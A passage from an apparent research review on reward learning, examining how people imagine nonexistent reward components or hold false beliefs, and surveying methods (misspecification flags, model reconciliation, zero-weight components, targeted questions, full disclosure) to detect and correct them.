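The best action therefore stays the same. Course notes from MIT (2022) prove this by showing that the value of every policy falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between policies don't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward guarantees this without further knowledge of the task. An imagined reward of 5 for each lane change doesn't have this form, because a car could earn 10 by moving left and back again.

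A coach can ignore imagined rewards of this form if it only wants people to perform well. If it wants them to understand the task, it can't rely on their choices to detect the mistake.

People's mistakes don't expose such rewards either. A common model of an imperfect decision-maker, called Boltzmann rationality, gives each action the probability

P(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s,b)),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Subtracting Φ(s) from every action value multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, which cancels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes a proof that only one other kind of change is undetectable in this model. That change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average.

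A missing component and an imagined one can therefore hide each other. Suppose that, on the road with the stalled lorry, a driver doesn't know about the crash penalty but imagines a toll of 8.70 for arriving by the right-hand lane. With a 92% chance of arriving, keeping the lane is worth 0.9 × 0.92 × 91.30 = 75.6 to her, which is the correct value. Nobody could tell from her choices on this road, however many they saw, that she swerves for the wrong reasons.

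Her errors could show up on a different road. If the chance of a crash were 4%, keeping the lane would be worth 0.9 × (96 − 4) = 82.8, more than the 81 for swerving. But she would value keeping the lane at only 0.9 × 0.96 × 91.30 = 78.9, so she would swerve unnecessarily. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cites two earlier studies that reduced this kind of ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

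Someone who never makes mistakes reveals even less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that optimal behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal. How often a person makes mistakes provides extra information because it depends on how much better one action seems than another. With β = 0.1, the person who doesn't know about the 100 would go left 73% of the time, since left seems better by 10, while the one who imagines the hazard would go left 95% of the time, since left seems better by 30.

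The robot would have to know β to use this difference. If the second person had a β of 0.033, they would also go left 73% of the time.

### False beliefs that look like rewards

The person who avoids the right exit may have misjudged the risk of getting there rather than imagined a penalty. Suppose the task has a real penalty of 100 for falling into a pit, and the route to the right exit is safe. Someone who believes they have a 60% chance of falling on the way values that exit at 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, the same value as for someone who imagines a hazard of 120. Telling the person who fears falling that there is no penalty of 120 wouldn't help, because they understand the rewards and are wrong only about the chance of falling.

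Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a robot can mistake a person's false belief for a reward. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two unfinished paths on a grid. Path A ends at the left edge. Path B is twice as long but makes progress towards the treasure. The person prefers A because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right. A robot that knows the grid doesn't wrap, and assumes the person knows this too, will infer a large reward on the left that the person never imagined.

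The mistake comes from how the robot interprets the choice. One existing method scores each step by how it compares with the best available action, which works only if the person's beliefs about the world are correct. Marklund and Van Roy instead use the "bootstrapped return":

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).

The first part adds up the rewards along the path. The second is the person's estimate of what will follow from the final state, s_T, which may be inaccurate. With a penalty of 1 per step, path A scores −1 + V(left edge), while B scores −2 plus the value of its final cell. Choosing A can therefore mean that the person thinks the left edge is a good place to be, even if there is no reward there.

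Comparing paths that end in the same cell distinguishes the two explanations, because V cancels and only the rewards along the way matter. A user who imagined a reward at the left edge would choose a longer path that collected it, while a user who only believed that the grid wrapped would choose the shorter path.

The paper proves that this approach recovers the person's goals under certain conditions, including that all their choices fit a single picture of how the future unfolds, correct or not. The method also requires comparisons between unfinished paths, which a coach doesn't get by simply watching someone do a task.

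False beliefs also cause problems when the user writes the reward. Someone who thinks the grid wraps might reward the robot for heading left, expecting it to reach the treasure that way. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that, in some tasks, no single reward function produces what the person wants both in the task as they imagine it and in the real one. The designer then can't treat the user's reward as correct and everything else as a mistake.

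### Evidence that beliefs change apparent preferences

Shaheen and colleagues tested the effect of false beliefs in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants planned routes to a cookie for a character called Elfie, avoiding holes. The goal stayed the same, but half the participants read that the ground was stable and the other half read that it was slippery near the holes. They then rated how likely Elfie was to slip and gave feedback in three games, by choosing between routes, correcting a route or placing obstacles that made her replan.

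The instructions changed people's ratings, and the ratings predicted their feedback. Across two versions of the scenery, the instructions' effect on feedback through beliefs averaged 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65). This effect didn't differ significantly between the three games, so a designer can't expect to avoid the problem by asking for another kind of feedback.

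In the model of slippery ground that the researchers used to generate routes, a tile next to a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping, and a fall gave −100. We estimate that an observer who assumed the ground was stable would have to imagine a penalty of roughly 33 on each of these tiles to explain why someone avoided them.

The measured beliefs didn't account for all of the change in feedback, and people may have been partly following what they took to be a hint. The instructions also described extreme cases, and most participants were students. Still, the trial is good evidence that feedback can change even when the goal stays the same.

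Some kinds of wrong assumption about a person distort the inferred reward more than others. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a contrived example in which the person's behaviour is unusual at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

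They also proved, more reassuringly, that the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the average error in the predicted behaviour. This requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it never becomes more attractive again. They found a similar pattern in simulations, including grids where people underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, and in a test based on ten people's attempts at Lunar Lander.

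This result doesn't support using an estimator that leaves out imagined components. Hong and colleagues assume that the person's reward is one of those the observer is considering, and that enough behaviour would identify it uniquely. Neither assumption holds for the person who imagines a hazard in the two-exit grid. Even with a better model of how people plan, the robot would still be choosing among rewards that leave out the imagined hazard.

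### Explanations that create false beliefs

The explanation itself may also lead a user to imagine a component that does not exist. HRA's Lunar Lander agent learned large positive values for components that were meant to be penalties. If the bar for fuel were positive, a user could reasonably conclude that burning fuel earns points. A user who then took the controls and fired the main engine for 100 unnecessary frames would lose 30 points.

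The tank agent's bars exaggerate the penalties for harming friends, which could mislead users in the other direction. A user might infer a penalty for fighting near friends, although the reward penalizes only hitting them.

Better-trained values would prevent these errors, but SPEAR overstates the danger on purpose. Tabrez and colleagues give the example "The center hallway is on fire". A simulated person who hears this message comes to believe in several fires that don't exist, as well as the real ones, and then takes the best route out. They justify such wording by arguing that a visitor may not know where Conference Room 3 is, so an accurate warning about a fire near it would be useless.

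To compare this benefit with its drawback, suppose that only two cells of the hallway are on fire. As in SPEAR's simulations, the reward is 100 for reaching an exit, −1 for each step and −100 for entering a fire. Without a warning, the visitor would take an eight-step route through both fires, for a total of 100 − 8 − 200 = −108. With either the broad warning about the hallway or a precise one about the lift and the copier, they would take the 12-step safe route, for a total of 88.

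Now suppose the visitor goes back for a colleague and starts again from a different room. From there, an exit is four steps away through three clear hallway cells.

| Situation | After the precise message | After the broad message |
|---|---|---|
| First escape | 88 | 88 |
| New room, with a 20-step detour available | 96 | 80 |
| New room, with no other way out | 96 | 0 |

After the broad message, the visitor expects the short route to be worth 96 − 300 = −204. They take the detour if there is one and otherwise stay where they are.

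The precise message is ten words longer. If each extra word loses one point, the same as a step, the broad message saves 10 points now but loses 16 later if the visitor has to take the detour. The broad message is therefore better unless the chance of a detour is above 10/16, or about 63%. If the visitor could be trapped, the loss is 96 points and the limit falls to about 10%. Broad wording therefore suits a single escape by someone who doesn't know the building, but is a poor choice for staff who will have to find their way around it as the fire spreads.

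A system can record the false beliefs it causes, but not the ones people already had. SPEAR updates its estimate of the person's reward function after each message, so it could later announce that part of the hallway is clear. But it looks for routes whose value falls below a failure threshold, and a safe detour worth 80 may not be low enough. Tabrez and colleagues accept this, noting that a longer route can still be a success if the person gets out safely.

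Users who imagine a hazard are unlikely to discover the mistake alone, because they avoid the place where they think it is. Users who imagine a reward can go to collect it and find nothing there, and users who don't know about a real hazard may run into it. Shaheen and colleagues make the same point about false beliefs in danger, since a cautious user may never allow the action that would disprove the belief.

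## Ways to detect and correct an imagined component

Five procedures could help a coach find or correct an imagined component, but they come from research on other problems, and applying them here is mostly inference. Soni and colleagues' study of the rescue robot is the closest to a direct test, but its average results don't show how well the explanations worked for the people who had read about false penalties.

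### Flagging behaviour that no candidate explains

A coach can at least notice when its list of candidates is inadequate. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed such a check for a robot arm that learns what people want. The arm moves a cup and considers three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. For each set of feature weights θ, it also estimates β, which measures how reliably the person chooses better actions in the Boltzmann model. A β near zero means that the person's behaviour looks random under those weights. The robot raises a flag if this is true of every θ:

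argmax_β b(β | θ) < ε, for all θ.

Here b(β | θ) is the robot's current probability for each β, and ε is a threshold that the designer sets.

One simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the three features. No set of weights explained this demonstration well, and the lowest values of β became the most likely. A real person's imperfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table still indicated the right weights, with a moderately high β.

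We can apply the same check to the person in the two-exit grid who imagines a hazard with a penalty of 120. At first there is no flag, because someone who knows only about the 10 would also go left. The robot then announces the 100 and drops the candidates who don't know about it. Someone who knows about both rewards and imagines nothing goes left with probability

1 / (1 + exp(90β)),

which is highest when β is 0. The same is true of someone who knows only about the 100. Another step to the left therefore makes β = 0 the best estimate for every remaining candidate, and the robot raises the flag.

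A single slip would have the same effect, so the robot should wait for more evidence. If people take the worse direction by accident 10% of the time, only one in a thousand would do so three times in a row.

Bobu and colleagues use a quicker check for physical corrections. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features as much as the person's push did. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else. A coach could compare routes in the same way. If someone takes 12 steps to collect rewards that were available in eight, an imagined component might explain the extra four.

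The check adds only one number to each candidate, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could also be a missed message, poor planning or a false belief about the world. It can also miss cases. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake an unlisted aim for slight noise, especially when it has many candidates.

They suggest that a robot can respond to a flag by asking for clarification or by ignoring the person's input. A coach should ask, because ignoring the input stops the robot from learning a wrong weight but doesn't correct the person's mistake.

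### Deleting as well as adding

If the robot knows what the person believes, it still has to decide what to say. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, solved this for classical planning, where a model is a set of statements such as "moving requires a tucked arm". Their search works as follows:

1. It starts from the user's set of statements.
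2. It tries single edits. An edit either adds a statement that only the robot's model contains or deletes one that only the user's model contains.
3. If no single edit is enough, it tries combinations, smallest first.
4. It stops when the robot's plan is the best one under the edited set. The edits are the explanation.

Every edit has to bring the user's model closer to the robot's, so the robot can't win someone over by denying a real penalty.

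The ability to delete matters for a person in the two-exit grid who doesn't know about the 100 and also imagines the hazard.

| Edits | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −120 | Left |
| Add the 100 | 10 | −20 | Left |
| Delete the hazard | 10 | 0 | Left |
| Both | 10 | 100 | Right |

RARE would find no explanation worth giving, because it can't delete components and considers only one at a time. The planning search would find the pair.

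Correcting only some of a person's mistakes can lead them to a worse choice. Suppose someone knows about both exits but imagines both the hazard and a bonus of 50 at the right exit. They value that exit at 100 − 120 + 50 = 30, so they go right. If they then learn that there is no bonus, the value falls to −20 and they go left. Chakraborti and colleagues' "minimally monotonic explanation" prevents this by ensuring that the robot's plan remains the best one whatever other differences the user discovers later. Here it would remove the hazard and could leave the bonus. Such an explanation can take much longer to find than the shortest one, about 1,100 seconds compared with 19 on one block-stacking problem.

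The experiments don't show whether deletion works. The test users' models were copies of the robot's model with facts removed, so every correction added a fact. The search also becomes much slower as the number of differences between the two models grows. On another block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds with ten.

Sreedharan and colleagues define a version for Markov decision processes that resets chosen rewards in the user's model to their true values, so an imagined penalty would become zero. Like the 2017 search, it needs the user's model in advance. If the robot has guessed that model wrongly, it may deny a hazard the person had never thought of.

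### Giving false components a weight of zero

A designer could estimate the user's reward model by extending the method of Kraske and colleagues, which finds the smallest change to the weights that would explain a user's choice. The designer would add plausible false components, each with a true weight of 0. If the estimated weight of one rises above zero, the user may be imagining that component.

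For example, a passenger believes that a driverless taxi earns more for a longer trip. The taxi chooses a short route, and she suggests one that is 4 km longer. The true reward has two components, time and smoothness, each with a weight of 1. The designer adds "pay for distance" with a weight of 0 and scores it at 0.75 points per kilometre. The differences in component value, long route minus short, are then −5 for time, +1 for smoothness and +3 for pay for distance.

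Under the true weights, the long route scores 4 points less than the short one (−5 + 1 = −4). If we hold the taxi's later behaviour fixed, an explanation has to close that 4-point gap. Changing one weight by 4 divided by the size of its difference between the routes is enough. The table also shows the case where the designer scores distance at 2 points per kilometre, which makes the third difference +8.

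| Possible error | Change in weight, distance scored at 0.75 | Change in weight, distance scored at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undervalues time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overvalues smoothness | 4 | 4 |
| Imagines pay for distance | 1.33 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the minimal explanation cuts the weight on time from 1 to 0.2, so the taxi tells her that she undervalues time. In the second, it raises the weight on distance from 0 to 0.5, so the taxi tells her that it earns nothing for distance. But her imagined pay is 1 point per kilometre in both columns (1.33 × 0.75 and 0.5 × 2), so the diagnosis depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

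We can remove this dependence by measuring each change against the usual spread of people's beliefs:

minimise Σ_c |φ̂_c − φ_c| / σ_c,

where σ_c is the typical spread of users' weights for component c. Suppose earlier passengers' weights on time had a spread of 0.5, and their beliefs about distance had a spread of 1 point per kilometre. Undervaluing time then costs 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and imagining pay for distance costs 1 whichever units the designer uses. The taxi would reach the second diagnosis in both cases. The designer would have to survey users to obtain these spreads.

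This approach adds only one weight for each false component, but a long list makes false diagnoses more likely, because any component that differs greatly between the two actions can serve as an explanation with a small weight. Weights also cannot be negative, so a bonus and a penalty for the same thing need separate entries. A designer who listed only a penalty for distance could not represent this passenger's belief.

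The list need not contain the user's exact idea. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features a person thinks in. They show that a substitute list can be enough if the person's features are linear combinations of the listed ones, in a way that fits the person's beliefs about what they observe. For example, a separate penalty for each column of the two-exit grid could represent a hazard in any column. The evidence must also be varied enough to determine the weights, which is harder with more features. They suggest building such lists from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and aims to learn what people value.

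### Asking questions that separate the explanations

A coach doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses behaviour to decide which question to ask. Its robot measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations:

σ_i² = Σ_j (φ_i(τ_j) − φ̄_i)² / (n − 1),

where φ_i(τ_j) is the value of feature i in demonstration j, φ̄_i is its average and n is the number of demonstrations. If someone's distance from a laptop varies widely, they weren't controlling it. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations that the robot then requests can distinguish indifference from inattention.

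To find imagined components, a coach could look for the opposite pattern, a feature that carries no reward but varies unusually little. Suppose someone crosses a room five times and passes a window at distances of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 metres, a variance of 0.2. Simulated people with the correct reward pass it at 1, 5, 2, 6 and 3 metres, a variance of 4.3. The person may believe that going near the window loses points. The coach needs the comparison with simulated people because in some rooms the shortest route always passes the window at the same distance.

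This use of variance is untested, and one step of the original method would work against it. The robot uses a language model to focus on task-relevant features so that it doesn't waste people's time, but a coach would need to keep irrelevant features that people might think matter. The number of feature sets to compare also doubles with each added feature, so the list has to stay short.

Once the coach has a few possible explanations, it can choose questions whose answers would differ depending on which explanation is correct. The table shows three people who all go left in the two-exit grid. The third knows about a real pit on the way to the right exit but wrongly believes that the chance of falling into it is 60%.

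| Question | Doesn't know about the 100 | Imagines the hazard | Fears the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you get for leaving by the right exit? | Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| What would you lose on the way there if you didn't fall? | Nothing | 120 | Nothing |

Two answers are enough to tell these people apart, while watching them step left any number of times might not be. But asking "Are you worried about a hazard on the right?" could create the belief that the coach is trying to detect, so open questions are safer. If the coach has to name components, it can include one that nobody is likely to believe in. When 20% of people agree that the colour of the walls loses them points, a 25% rate of agreement about the hazard is very weak evidence that people believed in it before being asked.

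Designers could first test the questioning inexpensively on simulated users. *BASIS* (2026) uses a language model to play users with a hidden false belief about their situation. The model is instructed to act on that belief consistently and, when an attempt fails, to try harder in the same direction. Designers could replace that belief with one about rewards. Real people may give up their beliefs more easily than simulated users, or be less able to describe them.

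### Listing every component and ruling out the rest

The simplest procedure is for the designer to show every reward component and its size, then state that nothing else gains or loses points. That statement matters because a list of real rewards doesn't contradict an imagined one. Someone who reads "10 for the left exit, 100 for the right" can still believe in an imagined hazard. By adding the statement, the designer can rule out the hazard without guessing whether anyone believes in it.

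In the example above, the full message would correct the first two people but wouldn't distinguish between them. The third would still go left, because the penalty for the pit is real and that person is wrong only about its probability.

People seem to find full disclosure natural when nothing limits them. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues had people explain 12 rescue plans to a teammate whose outdated map differed from theirs on where debris blocked the way. The 12 people who could explain as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another ten, told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave only the corrections that the plan required.

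This part of the study shows how people explain, but it doesn't measure what their teammates would have understood. Many participants added notes, and they were more sure that the map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. The researchers suggest that the full lists were popular partly because they were short and participants had no time limit. They warn that longer lists could overload the listener, and Sanneman and Shah found a higher workload with fuller information about rewards.

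A complete list of reward components can also mislead users. If they are told that nothing else counts, that must be true of the reward the agent actually receives, which the tank game's published rules did not match. Users may also conclude that the agent is indifferent to anything off the list, such as the tank's health, and so replace one wrong prediction with another. Designers should therefore explain that an agent may protect something that earns no reward in itself.

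### Testing the procedures on planted beliefs

One experiment could test all five procedures, provided that the researchers know who imagines what. They could create the beliefs with a practice game that differs from the main one, and assign people to four groups at random:

- For the first group, crossing to the right exit really does cost 120 points in practice. The main game has no such penalty.
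- For the second, the right exit is worth nothing in practice and 100 in the main game.
- For the third, the floor near a pit is slippery in practice and dry in the main game.
- For the fourth, the two games are the same.

Participants are not told about the changes. If the practice works, people in the first three groups will go left in the main game, each group for a different reason. A random half of each group should list the rewards before playing. Their lists would show whether they formed the intended beliefs, and comparing the two halves would show whether asking about beliefs changes what people do.

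| Procedure | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | How often the robot raises it in each group after announcing the 100 | It is as common in the fourth group as in the first |
| Deletion | Who goes right after hearing that crossing costs nothing | People in the first group still go left |
| Zero-weight component | How often the robot names the hazard in the first group, with the listed penalty at 60 and at 240 | The diagnosis changes with the listed penalty |
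| Questions | How well people's answers identify their group | People in the second group start to mention a hazard |
| Complete list | Who goes right after the list, with and without the final sentence | The final sentence makes no difference in the first group |

The third group is a check on the first two procedures. The flag will probably appear there too, which would confirm that the flag alone can't identify an imagined reward. Denying the hazard should have little effect on people who fear the pit.

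### When the reward should change instead

A user who imagines a component may have noticed something the designer forgot. Suppose a passenger believes her taxi loses points for passing within a metre of a cyclist. The reward has no such penalty, but many people would say it should have one. Telling her that close passes don't affect the reward would correct her reward model without fixing the reward itself.

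The coach should therefore ask whether she thinks the component exists and whether she thinks it should. If she thinks the taxi is rewarded for distance but doesn't want that reward, the coach only needs to correct her. If she wants the taxi to keep away from cyclists, the coach should also pass her answer to the designer.

*Expectation Alignment* gives a test for whether the reward is at fault. It represents what a person wants as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. The passenger's limit on close passes is zero. A reward that she thinks will keep the agent within this limit is misspecified if at least one of the agent's best policies under that reward breaks it.

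Suppose a close pass saves time worth 2 points and has no other effect on the reward. The taxi's best policy is then to pass close, so the reward needs to change, and any penalty above 2 for a close pass would be enough. If the roads were so wide that the taxi always kept its distance anyway, the current reward would already meet her expectation there.

Copying the imagined component straight into the reward is unsafe because the component may depend on a false belief about the world. *Expectation Alignment* describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the switches will write a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state. She would also reject any reward that worked, because in her model it leads to the unsafe state. She still knows which outcome she wants, so the designer should ask her for that and choose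 the reward accordingly.

Rewards inferred from people's choices have the same weakness. In the wrapped-grid example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot that pursued the inferred reward could keep pushing against the left edge.

Several of the methods above could correct either the user's model or the system's. Kraske and colleagues mention that their procedure could update the system's weights, and Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a user who argues that the robot's model should change. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents a system designed to correct the agent's reward. The agent explains its learned reward by showing how much each feature of a situation contributes. If a human tester rejects the explanation, the agent offers one based on a different reward that also fits its data, and the tester picks the better of the two. The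 agent then updates its reward and tries again.

One example is a car whose training data include people walking dogs but no dogs on their own. The car might learn to stop only when a person and a dog appear together. An explanation that gives "dog" little weight would reveal this before the car meets a stray. But the method assumes the tester can reason correctly about what the reward should contain. A tester who believed dogs always get out of the way of cars might approve the faulty explanation, so the designer needs to check the tester's beliefs about the world before accepting the correction.
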